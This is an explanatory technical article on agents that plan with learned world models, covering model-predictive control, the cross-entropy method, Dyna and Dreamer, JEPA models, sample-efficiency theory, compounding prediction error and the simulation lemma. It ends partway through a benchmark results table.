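# Efficiency and robustness in agents that plan by internal simulation

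## What does it mean for an agent to simulate before it acts?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car, or a program that plays video games. Some agents look ahead using a *world model*, a component that predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. They compare courses of action on these predictions before trying any of them. A chess program can look ahead with the exact rules of chess, but a robot has no exact rules for the friction of a table or the weight inside a box. Its world model is therefore usually learned from data, and will be wrong in some situations.

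Simulated trials use few resources compared with real ones, and one model can be used for many goals, so an agent with a good model may need far less real experience. But its decisions are only as sound as its model's predictions. A planner can choose a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong about it, and a change in the world, such as a new surface under the box, can make a good model inaccurate.

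### A robot, a box and a mark

*Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm task simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms of planning by simulation. The arm pushes a box along a table with its closed gripper until the box reaches a marker. One camera films from the side and another from the wrist. A run succeeds if at least half of the box crosses the marker and the box ends up within about 25 degrees of its starting orientation.

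The *state* is the smallest set of facts that, together with the actions still to come, determines what will happen. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), gives much the same definition. In the box example, the state is the box's position, angle and speed, and the gripper's position. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver, here two camera images. It can leave out facts that matter, such as a weight hidden in one side of the box. An *action* is one command, here a small movement of the gripper. The *dynamics* are the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s. They are probabilities because the same push does not always move the box the same distance.

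A *reward* is a number, one per step, that measures how well the task is going, for instance 1 while the box sits on the marker and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to situations. The usual aim is a policy with a high *return*, the sum of all rewards with later ones marked down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, so a box that arrives sooner earns more. With a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ), which *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls the *effective horizon*. It is roughly the number of steps ahead that count, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The weight on rewards falls gradually, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 percent of its full value. The standard bounds on the harm from a model's errors, discussed later, depend on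 the effective horizon.

A world model approximates the dynamics. The simplest way to build one, which Luo and colleagues describe for small problems, is to count how often each outcome occurred. If 18 of 20 recorded pushes against the middle of the box sent it straight and two turned it, the model assigns "straight" a probability of 0.9. Counting fails when the states are camera images, because no two images are exactly alike. Engineers instead train a neural network on the recorded steps until its predicted next states are close to the ones that followed. A complete model also predicts the reward, though in many tasks the designers specify the reward themselves and only the dynamics have to be learned from data.

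Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark for world models, reduces a world model to two functions. The first turns recent observations into an internal state. The second takes a state and an action and returns the next state and its reward. A separate procedure, the *planner*, selects the actions. Repeatedly applying the second function, each time to the last state it returned and the next action, produces a *rollout*, a simulated sequence of future states and rewards.

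Researchers do not use the term "world model" consistently. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points out that it now also covers internal representations that capture regularities in the data but contain no separate dynamics function. Such representations may be useful, but a planner cannot run them forward to compare possible actions.

### The loop

With a model and a planner in place, the robot goes through the same steps again and again:

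1. The cameras take their pictures, and an *encoder*, a neural network, turns them into the model's internal state.
2. The planner proposes a batch of action sequences, say a few hundred different series of pushes.
3. The world model predicts, step by step, where each series would take the box.
4. The planner scores each prediction, either by its total predicted reward or by how close its end comes to the goal.
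5. The robot executes the first action of the best series, or the first few.
6. The cameras take new pictures, the planner throws away the rest of the old plan, and the loop starts over.

Control engineers call this *model-predictive control*, and its core is the replanning in the last step. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent discards most of each plan because errors accumulate along a rollout, making the early part more trustworthy than the late part. Suppose the model predicts that the box will slide straight, but it turns by five degrees. The next picture shows the turned box, and the next plan starts from there. Replanning corrects the starting point of each prediction but doesn't change the model, so if the model is wrong about how this box responds to a push, every new plan repeats the mistake.

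Agents vary a lot in how far ahead they look and how often they replan. The planner of Suliga and colleagues looks one step ahead and replans after every action. *SE-JEPA* (2026), which also works on pushing tasks, executes five actions from each plan and allows at most 30 replans, so an attempt can last no more than 150 actions.

The scoring step hides a design choice. Many recent systems use no reward at all. The user supplies a picture of the goal, the encoder processes it like any other picture, and the planner looks for the actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to it:

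cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖²

Here ẑ_H is the predicted internal state at the end of an H-step rollout, and z_goal is the encoded goal picture. To give the robot a new task, the user replaces the goal picture. However, the planner minimises the distance between two lists of numbers inside a network, which may not match the distance between the box and the marker on the table.

### The cross-entropy method

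A planner cannot try every series of pushes, because there are infinitely many. The most common solution in recent robotics work is the *cross-entropy method*, which samples sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again near those. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) gives the full procedure. Its agent, PlaNet, learned from images to perform simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart.

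PlaNet's planner looks 12 steps ahead. It begins with a bell curve for each component of each of the 12 actions, centred on zero. From these curves it draws 1,000 action sequences, has the world model roll out each one, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then keeps the 100 best sequences and refits the curves to them. If a⁽ᵏ⁾ are the K best sequences, the new centre for step t is

μₜ = (1/K) Σₖ aₜ⁽ᵏ⁾

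and the new width is, near enough, their average distance from that centre. After ten such rounds the agent executes the centre of the first action's curve, takes in the next image, and starts again from curves centred on zero. One decision thus takes 10,000 rollouts, or 120,000 predicted steps.

In the box example, the first round contains pushes in every direction, most of them useless. The few predicted to bring the box nearer to the marker are roughly forward, so the second round consists mostly of forward pushes, and later rounds refine details such as how far off-centre to push. The method needs only scores from the model, so it works with almost any kind of world model.

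More recent planners use smaller batches. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) uses 300 candidates, keeps 30 and runs 30 rounds. Each candidate has five planned actions, and the environment holds each action for five steps, so a rollout covers 25 steps of the task. *SE-JEPA* draws 200 candidates, keeps 30 and stops after ten rounds. The box-pushing planner runs only two rounds.

Planning further ahead can make an agent perform worse, even when its predictions are perfect. Hafner and colleagues gave their planner the true simulator instead of a learned model and tested it on making a simulated cheetah run. A horizon of six steps was too short, about eight worked best, and much longer horizons hurt performance because there were too many possible action sequences for the planner to search effectively.

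### When the simulation happens

In the loop above, the agent simulates when it needs to choose an action. PlaNet has no stored policy, so it chooses every action by search. The same world model can also be used earlier, during training.

The classic example is Dyna-Q, which Richard Sutton published in 1991. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. As Gammelli and colleagues lay it out, each real step has three uses. The agent improves Q with it:

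Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α sets the size of the correction and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. It then improves the world model with the same step. Finally it picks n situations and actions from its past, lets the model predict the outcomes, and applies the same correction to each prediction. With n = 50, one real push yields 51 corrections.

Dreamer, a more recent line of agents, learns its behaviour entirely from simulated experience, often called "imagined" experience. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the world model predicts outcomes, a second network (the critic) estimates their long-run value, and a third (the actor) learns to choose actions that lead to high-value outcomes. An earlier version, in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), could simulate 2,500 trajectories in parallel on one graphics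 processor. After training, the world model still turns each new image into the compact internal state that the actor uses, but the actor chooses an action without simulating what will follow. A robot trained this way would still react to what its cameras show as it pushed the box. But if the simulated box slid differently from the real one, the robot may have learned the wrong habits, and it would not search for a better action before moving.

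A language-model agent can simulate in words. It drafts an action, such as a click on a web page or a change to a program, predicts what will happen, and then decides whether to go ahead. The same network may both propose the actions and serve as the world model. In a related design, the agent writes its simulator as a computer program. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), the agent first experiments, then writes the program, estimates the unknown quantities in it and checks plans against it. One task is to release balloons so that a box settles at a certain height. It helps to check a plan first because a release cannot be undone and an overshoot can burst a balloon. The program can be useful even if some of its predictions are wrong. In a bridge-building task, it mispredicted the pose of a lifted beam, but the agent still used it to screen the placement of single blocks, then measured the real beam's tilt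 before choosing the final release height.

Many successful agents go directly from situation to action without simulating first. *Model-free* agents learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward, as Dyna-Q would if its simulated steps were removed. *Imitation* policies, such as the Diffusion Policy that Suliga and colleagues use as a comparison, copy recorded demonstrations.

The distinction between model-based and model-free agents is less sharp than it sounds. Q(s, a) also predicts the future, but only the return for one reward. If someone moves the marker to the other end of the table, a world model still correctly predicts how the box slides, while the Q-values still estimate returns for the old marker position. And a trained Dreamer policy chooses actions without simulating future steps, just as a model-free policy does. Comparing agents with and without simulation therefore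 means little unless the comparison specifies whether they simulate during training or when choosing an action.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

*AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) traces planning with a model to the control theory of the 1970s. In 1990, a year before Dyna, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that neural networks could learn the model and then be used to train the agent. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea in 2018 with agents that learned to drive a virtual car and play a video game inside their own simulations. By then the difficulty was in modeling images. A model that predicts the next camera frame pixel by pixel uses much of its capacity on wood grain and shadows, which don't affect where the box goes.

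A *latent world model* predicts a list of features instead. PlaNet did this in part: it learned its features by reconstructing images, but its planner never generated one. The *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, drops the reconstruction. An encoder turns each observation oₜ into features zₜ, and a predictor takes zₜ and the action aₜ and produces a guess ẑₜ₊₁ at the next features. Training shrinks the error

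‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

where zₜ₊₁ comes from encoding the next real frame. The argument for it, in the words of *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), is a "hypothesis": that the future is easier to predict in learned features than in raw observations. There is some support for it by now. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a probing study in which training on prediction, and not on reconstruction, made the features informative about actions.

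The error above can fall to zero if the encoder maps every picture to the same list of numbers, but the features are then worthless. Researchers call this *collapse*, and much of the engineering in JEPA models goes into preventing it. Maes and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the features towards a bell-curve distribution with equal spread in every direction, which a single repeated point cannot have. Suliga and colleagues avoid collapse by freezing an encoder that already works on images in general.

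A latent representation can contain more numbers than the image has colour values. The encoder in the box-pushing system does this, cutting each 224-by-224 image into 196 patches and describing each patch with 1,280 numbers, about 250,000 in all. Maes and colleagues use 192 numbers for a whole image. They trained a separate network to turn their model's predicted features back into pictures, which showed the general layout of the scene well but did not fully preserve finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper. That could be good enough for pushing a box that may arrive up to 25 degrees askew, but a robot fitting a key into a lock would have more trouble.

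## What does internal simulation save, and what does it cost?

An agent can be efficient in three ways: it can need few real-world steps to learn a task (*sample efficiency*), little computation to choose each action, and little or no retraining when given a new goal. Planning with a world model usually saves real-world steps and retraining but requires more computation. PlaNet does this extra computation at every decision, whereas Dreamer does it during training.

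*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* reports an early maze experiment in which plain Q-learning, which is Dyna-Q without the simulated steps, needed 531,000 real steps to find the best route and made one correction to its estimates per step. Dyna needed only 62,000 real steps but made 3,055,000 corrections, so it took 88 percent fewer real steps and did nearly six times the computing. Since it saved 469,000 steps and made 2,524,000 additional corrections, Dyna takes less time overall if a real step takes more than about 5.4 times as long as a correction. That may not be true in a maze that exists only inside a computer. Dyna would be much faster for a robot arm, which might take a second to push a box while a computer makes a correction like this in microseconds.

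### Why a model can learn from fewer trials

Suppose the robot pushes the box and the box stops well short of the marker, so the reward is zero. A model-free agent that has never reached the marker learns almost nothing from this push, because all its estimates of future reward were already zero. But a world model can learn from how far the box slid and how much it turned, whatever the reward was.

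A model also lets the agent reuse its experience. Testing 1,000 pushing strategies ten times each on a real table takes 10,000 attempts. With a model, the agent can estimate the return of all 1,000 from one set of recorded pushes, as long as the recordings cover the situations the strategies lead to.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) set out the opposing argument in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* before giving their own results. A model usually has more unknowns than a policy, and an agent can waste data learning parts of the world that don't matter for the task. We can't tell by intuition alone which effect is larger.

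### What the theory proves

The cleanest comparison comes from a standard problem in control engineering, the *linear-quadratic regulator*. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

The state x consists of n numbers and the action u of d numbers, with d no larger than n. The cost is quadratic, so doubling the distance from the target quadruples the cost. The agent does not know the matrices A and B.

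*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) first compares two ways to estimate the long-run cost of a fixed controller. The model-based method fits the matrix that maps each state to the next and computes the cost from it. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits the cost function directly. For a certain family of systems whose state has n dimensions, the squared error after m steps is at most of order n²/m for the model-based method and at least of order n³/m for the model-free method. Ignoring constant factors, the model-free method therefore needs roughly 20 times as much data when the state has 20 dimensions. Tu and Recht also prove that no method can improve on n²/m by more than a constant factor in this family.

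They then compare ways of finding a good controller from N trials of H steps each. The model-free method is *policy gradient*, which varies its actions at random and shifts the policy towards the variations that did well. Its results are noisy, so practitioners subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of how well the agent would have done anyway.

| Method | Excess cost after N trials | Relative size for n = 10, d = 5, H = 100 |
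|---|---|---|
| Fit a model, then compute the controller | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | H²dn³/N | 1,000,000 |
| Policy gradient, exact value function as baseline | Hdn²/N | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantage function | d²n/N | 5 |

The right-hand column ignores constant factors, so only its orders of magnitude are meaningful. The last row shows that most of the gap disappears when the model-free method has the exact *advantage function*, which gives how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. But computing exact advantages requires knowledge of the dynamics, which Tu and Recht grant to the model-free method. Their assumptions are also narrow. Actions carry no penalty, the controller can cancel the predictable part of the state at every step, and the results hold only as the number of trials grows without limit. The true system is also linear, like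 the fitted model, so the model's errors shrink toward zero with enough data.

Sun and colleagues prove a much larger gap in a different setting. They construct a family of up to 2ᴴ tasks, each H steps long. On every task, a model-based algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of trials that grows only polynomially with H. Any model-free algorithm that uses far fewer than 2ᴴ trials (2ᴴ is over a billion when H = 30) does badly on at least one task. On that task, with probability at least one third, its policy falls short of the best one by more than half of the maximum possible reward.

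The result depends heavily on what counts as model-free. In Sun and colleagues' definition, a model-free algorithm has no access to the state itself, only to the scores that a fixed set of functions gives to the state and each action. In the theorem, these functions are the optimal Q-functions and policies of all the models that the model-based algorithm is considering. The model-free algorithm therefore can't distinguish two states with identical scores, even if they lead to different places. The paper also shows that a richer set of functions can reveal the missing information and remove the gap. The theorem makes a strong assumption that favours the model-based algorithm, which is that the true dynamics are among its candidate models. The theorem is also about the number of trials, not computing time. Its tasks are *factored* problems, a class in which planning is NP-hard even with a perfect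 model, so no known algorithm plans efficiently in all of them.

In small problems, where the agent can keep a table with an entry for every state, the difference in trials nearly disappears, according to earlier work that Sun and colleagues cite. The model's main drawback in these problems is the memory it needs. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 time steps, a table of Q-values has a million entries, while a table of transition probabilities has a billion. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that the model-based approach can often reach the lowest possible number of samples but uses more memory and computation.

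Both gaps seem to arise because a model saves trials when the dynamics are simpler to describe than the best behaviour. In the linear-quadratic problem, the model predicts n numbers, while the model-free estimate uses about n²/2 features. In the factored problems, each variable depends on only a few others, but the optimal policy may have no compact description. The dynamics are plausibly simpler than the best behaviour for pushing a box, since a few physical quantities govern its motion, but less plausibly so for a task where a simple habit works in a complicated world.

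### What current systems save

DreamerV3, the 2023 version of Dreamer, was published in *Nature* in 2025. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports results on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. DreamerV3 was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Its imagined rollouts are only 16 steps long, and the critic estimates the return after that. Larger versions of the network, which use more computation, scored higher and needed less interaction with the environment to solve a task.

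Its successor, Dreamer 4, trained without interacting with the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and then improved the policy only inside that model. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, the agent made an iron pickaxe 29 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for an imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model. An earlier agent from OpenAI had used about 100 times as much video and rarely got beyond making sticks. However, Dreamer 4 found a diamond in only 0.7 percent of episodes, while experienced human players need about 20 minutes per diamond.

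Training took a lot of computing power. The model has two billion parameters and trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips. It produces 21 frames per second when run interactively on one high-end graphics processor, and the real game runs at 20, so simulating Minecraft is hardly faster than playing it. But Hafner and colleagues use the game as a stand-in for robotics, where a half-trained policy can break things and somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt.

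They also measured how much of the data has to include actions. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours included the player's actions, the model achieved 85 percent of the improvement that full action data brought on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. A world model can learn most of what it needs from video without recorded actions, which matters for robots because video is plentiful and recordings of robot commands are scarce.

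V-JEPA 2, a latent world model from 2025, applies the same idea to real robot arms. The researchers first trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, according to *World Models* (2026). They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which included failed attempts and had no reward labels. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the planner used goal images and the cross-entropy method to control arms in two new laboratories without task-specific training.

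*From Generation to Simulation* reports about 16 seconds of planning per action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generated video frames. In the reaching task, one action could bring the gripper at most about 13 centimetres closer to its goal, so moving half a metre takes at least four actions and about a minute of planning. The box-pushing robot of Suliga and colleagues is slower, at 28 seconds per control step.

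Some imitation policies, like planners, can change goals without retraining. Octo, the imitation policy that *V-JEPA 2* uses for comparison, accepts a goal image as input. But such a policy can take only the kind of goal it saw in training, while a planner can use any score computed from its predictions, such as a penalty for passing near a glass. Researchers have often left this advantage unused. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, points out that most earlier work trained a separate model and policy for each task.

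Planning time per decision has fallen quickly in 2026. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, *WA-JEPA* (2026) reports 32 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1,047 for LeWorldModel's cross-entropy planner. Its method uses the world model's predictions to refine one proposed plan instead of scoring hundreds of candidates. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts the outcome of a whole action sequence at once instead of step by step. This made planning 2.41 times as fast as with INTACT, a competing planner, with an average success rate of 96.5 percent on four tasks. These are small simulated problems, so the times don't compare directly with V-JEPA 2's 16 seconds, but they do suggest that much of the older planners' computing went on unnecessary search.

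### Simulated experience that made agents worse

The strongest evidence against a general saving comes from Dyna-style agents, which train on a mix of real and simulated steps. A widely used one, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), adds short simulated rollouts to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm. Without the simulated data, MBPO is the same as SAC, so any difference between the two comes from the simulation.

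Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, compared MBPO and SAC on two popular collections of simulated robot tasks, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both collections use the same physics engine and contain similar tasks, such as making a humanoid or a one-legged hopper move. MBPO learned faster than SAC in Gym, but it mostly did worse in the DeepMind suite, where on six of fifteen tasks it never improved on a random policy. Aligned Latent Models, a Dyna-style method built on a different base algorithm, failed in the same way. The researchers tried 174 combinations of settings on two of the failed tasks, and none helped.

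They then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which made every prediction correct. MBPO now learned something on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of six tasks it still did not consistently beat SAC. They concluded that the gap between the two collections was fundamental.

A year later, in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, the same researchers (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its model. First, a single network predicts both the state and the reward, and in the DeepMind tasks the rewards are so small next to the state values that errors in predicting them barely affected training. The predicted rewards clustered near zero even where the real ones were high. Because 95 percent of the agent's training data was simulated, its value estimates also fell and it stopped improving. Second, the network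 predicted the *change* in the state instead of the next state, which made its predictions much more uncertain on these tasks.

Rescaling the two targets separately and directly predicting the next state fixed both problems, though neither change was enough by itself. The repaired algorithm beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had failed, and it still performed well in Gym. The two remaining tasks involve the hopper, whose contact sensor readings jump abruptly. With that sensor removed, the repaired algorithm matched SAC on one of them.

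So "fundamental" was too strong a word. The new diagnosis still does not easily explain the test with perfect predictions, because a perfect model has neither of the two faults, yet agents using one failed to beat SAC on most of the tasks. How these agents learn from simulated data probably matters too, apart from the data's accuracy. The algorithm has about a thousand citations, yet it failed this badly on a standard set of tasks for years before anyone explained why. One reason may be that the experiments take so long to run. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimate that reproducing a single one of their comparisons with the original code would have taken 104 days on one graphics processor. They cut this to about four days by rewriting the code.

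### Prediction without simulation

Agents may not need to simulate at all if their efficiency comes from learning to predict. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with an agent called MR.Q. The agent learns its features by predicting the next features, the reward and the end of the episode, but it never uses these predictions to plan or to generate training data. Its model-free value function and policy use the features directly.

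The researchers ran MR.Q with one set of settings on 118 tasks from four benchmarks. It had the best average score on the DeepMind tasks, both with images and with direct measurements of the robot's state, and came slightly behind a specialised model-free method in Gym. DreamerV3 did better on Atari games, with 40 times as many parameters. When the researchers removed the prediction training, MR.Q's scores fell on all four benchmarks, most of all in Gym and Atari. This supports their suggestion that the main value of a world model in such tasks may be the features it teaches the agent. Dreamer 4 offers some further support. Even before any training in imagination, imitation policies did better with its world model's features than with those of Gemma 3, though training in imagination then improved them further.

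Reports of DreamerV3's sample efficiency differ. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite it as a Dyna-style agent with state-of-the-art sample efficiency in the DeepMind suite. In Fujimoto and colleagues' comparison, which covers 28 tasks from that suite and stops after 500,000 steps, DreamerV3 failed to learn the dog and humanoid tasks at all. A claim that simulation saves experience is therefore incomplete without the tasks and the number of steps.

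MR.Q's designers say it is not equipped for tasks where rewards are very hard to find, or where the current observation leaves out facts the agent needs. The benchmarks keep the goal fixed, so the scores don't reflect the retraining MR.Q would need for a new goal.

### When the saving is real

Simulation is most useful when real steps are slow or risky. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that model-based methods win when interaction is scarce or costly, or when the agent needs features that transfer between tasks. Yang gives examples beyond robotics. An agent that designs machine-learning models gets few attempts because training one can take days, and a laboratory experiment can take months to confirm a result. An agent learning to use a computer might get feedback instantly, but its mistakes could spend money from a real account. These constraints don't apply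 in a video game that runs on the same processor as the agent, and a model-free method with good features is hard to beat there.

Any measure of what simulation saves also has to include experience that other people collected. Dreamer 4 needed no trials of its own because people had already played for 2,541 hours, and V-JEPA 2 used its 62 hours of robot data on top of a million hours of video and several years of processor time. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that any evaluation of learning in imagination should count the resources used for data, model training and rollouts. If an agent uses the same model for a hundred goals, the resources used per goal may be small. But a robot that will push one kind of box to one marker for its whole working life could well use fewer resources by practising for a few more days in the real world.

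Finally, simulation takes time, and the world can change while the agent computes. A 16-second delay is harmless if the agent is planning to move a box on a table, but too long if it needs to catch a falling cup. In tests where plans had to meet a deadline, Zhang and colleagues' fast planner succeeded 87.67 percent of the time on average. An agent that simulates only during training, as Dreamer does, avoids most of this delay.

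## How do small prediction errors grow along a simulation?

Suppose the world model predicts that a push will move the box two centimetres straight ahead, and the real box moves two centimetres but also turns by one degree. The prediction is good for a single step, but the model starts its next prediction from the predicted box instead of the real one. It simulates a push against a face that is square to the gripper, while the real gripper meets the face at a slight angle and turns the box further. After a dozen pushes, the simulated box may sit on the marker while the real one has turned away from the gripper. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

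How fast the error grows depends on the dynamics. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a simple bound for worlds without randomness. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, measured as a distance. Let L be the largest factor by which one real step can stretch the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. At each step the old error grows by a factor of at most L, and the model adds at most ε. After k steps the error is therefore at most

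ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Over PlaNet's 12 planned steps, this comes to 12ε if L = 1, almost 40ε if L = 1.2, and less than 5ε if L = 0.8. When a box slides between two rails, L is small, at least sideways, because the rails push the box back into line. If the robot pushes the box with a single fingertip, L is above 1, because a push slightly off-centre turns the box and makes the next push more off-centre.

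The bound assumes that ε holds in every state the rollouts visit, but this is often false. Engineers train the model on recorded steps, which all begin in real states. A rollout soon feeds the model states that no recording contains, such as a box that slightly overlaps the gripper. The recordings don't show what follows from these states, so the model's next error can be larger than any error measured on the recordings.

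Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that the states predicted by a model of a simulated running cheetah began to blow up after about ten steps. They then added layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size at every step and so limits how far one prediction can move the state. With this change, the predicted states stayed within a realistic range for hundreds of steps, although they could still be wrong.

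Another remedy is to train the model on its own rollouts, so it learns to continue from imperfect predictions. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, did this with simulated data from a four-legged robot. The table gives the prediction error 32 and 160 steps ahead, on a scale where 1 is the typical spread of the data.

| Length of training rollouts | Error at 32 steps | Error at 160 steps | Rollout steps computed |
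|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8 | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Fixed at 32 | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The model that trained mostly on 8-step rollouts did best at 32 steps and worst at 160, so choosing a model by a short-horizon test would have led to the wrong choice for long simulations. The adaptive method stops each training rollout when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, so rollouts start short and lengthen as the model improves.

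### The simulation lemma

An agent's designers usually care more about the return than about distances between states. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, bounds the error in a model's estimate of a return. Assume that the model gets rewards right and only its dynamics are wrong. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1−γ).

The model error δ is the largest *total variation distance* between the predicted and true next-state probabilities, over all states and actions. This distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a push sends the box straight 90 percent of the time and turns it 10 percent of the time, and the model predicts 91 and 9 percent, the distance is 0.01.

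Now take any fixed policy, and let D be the largest gap, over all starting states, between its true expected return and the return the model predicts. The proof takes four steps:

1. The immediate reward is the same in both worlds, so the gap comes entirely from later rewards, which count with a factor γ.
2. The model misplaces at most δ of the probability of the next state. The worst case is to move it from a state with the highest possible return to one with a return of zero, which changes the average by δ/(1−γ). After discounting, this adds at most γδ/(1−γ) to the gap.
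3. The model's estimates of the returns from those next states are also off, by at most D each. This adds at most γD.
4. Together, D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD. Solving for D gives

D ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²

The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) appears twice in the error bound, because a wrong prediction can affect all later rewards and the model can make one at every step. With a per-step error of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the estimate can be off by at most 0.90 out of a maximum return of 10. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times as long and the bound 110 times as large. The bound is then 99 out of a maximum return of 100, which rules out almost nothing.

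Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found where the proof gives too much away. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1 percent of the probability at every step, which adds up to 200 percent after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead follow the probability that the real and the simulated world still have in common. At least a fraction 1−δ of this overlap survives each step, so at least (1−δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. For δ = 0.01 that is 37 percent after 100 steps. The overlapping part earns the same reward in both worlds, so only the rest can cause a gap:

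D ≤ Σₜ γᵗ [1 − (1−δ)ᵗ] = γδ / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ)))

The two bounds compare as follows for δ = 0.01:

| γ | Maximum return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At γ = 0.999, the older bound is ten times the highest possible return. The new bound always stays below that maximum, and it can't be improved without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches the bound exactly. Suppose the box rests on the marker and will stay there, earning 1 per step, but the model assigns a 1 percent chance at every step to the box sliding off and never coming back. At γ = 0.99, the true return is 100 and the model's estimate is about 50, because the error has the same effect as lowering γ to 0.98.

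The lemma compares how one policy performs in the model and in the real environment. An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice the lemma's bound, because the model may underestimate the truly best policy and overestimate the one the agent picks. If the model is 99 percent right in every situation and γ = 0.99, that loss can reach 99.5 out of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing over a horizon of 100 steps.

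### What a worst case leaves open

These figures describe the worst case and don't predict how well a real agent will do. A model reaches the bound only if it is wrong by the full δ at every step, always in the direction that does the most damage. Real errors may partly cancel, for instance if the model sometimes turns the box too far to the left and sometimes too far to the right. They may also concern things that don't affect the return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that ignores the static predicts the next image badly but gets the return of every policy right.

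Total variation is also a strict measure for physical tasks because it ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If the model predicts with certainty that the box will stop at one point, and the box is in fact certain to stop a millimetre away, the distance is 1, the same as if the box were certain to stop a metre away. Bounds built on geometric distance, like the one with L above, suit robots better.

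A low average error can be misleading. Luo and colleagues point out that the largest error over all states and actions is hard to assess in practice. Engineers can instead measure the average error on recorded data. One version of the lemma uses this average, but it needs a second term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data, and both terms still grow with the square of the effective horizon. As Dann and colleagues note, a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and fail on a single crucial transition. If the robot has rarely pushed the box near the edge of the table, wrongly predicting that the box stops at the edge instead of falling will barely raise the average error.

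### Drift in current models

The best recent evidence on how far predictions drift comes from *WorldOracle*, a benchmark published by Duan, Chen and colleagues in October 2026. It gives a world model the first camera image of a real recording and the full list of commands that followed. The model then generates the rest of the video without seeing any more real images, and the researchers compare the result with the real recording. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts to pick fruit, hang a towel, pour water or open a drawer. The benchmark includes failed attempts, about 40 percent of the total, because a useful model has to predict failures too.

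The overall score runs from 0 to 100. It averages three measures: whether each attempt ends in the right physical state, whether the arm and the objects are in the right places, and how closely the image around them matches the real one. These are the results on one two-armed robot, the AgiBot G2:

| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full episode | Physical state, first 30 seconds | Physical state, full episode |
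|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
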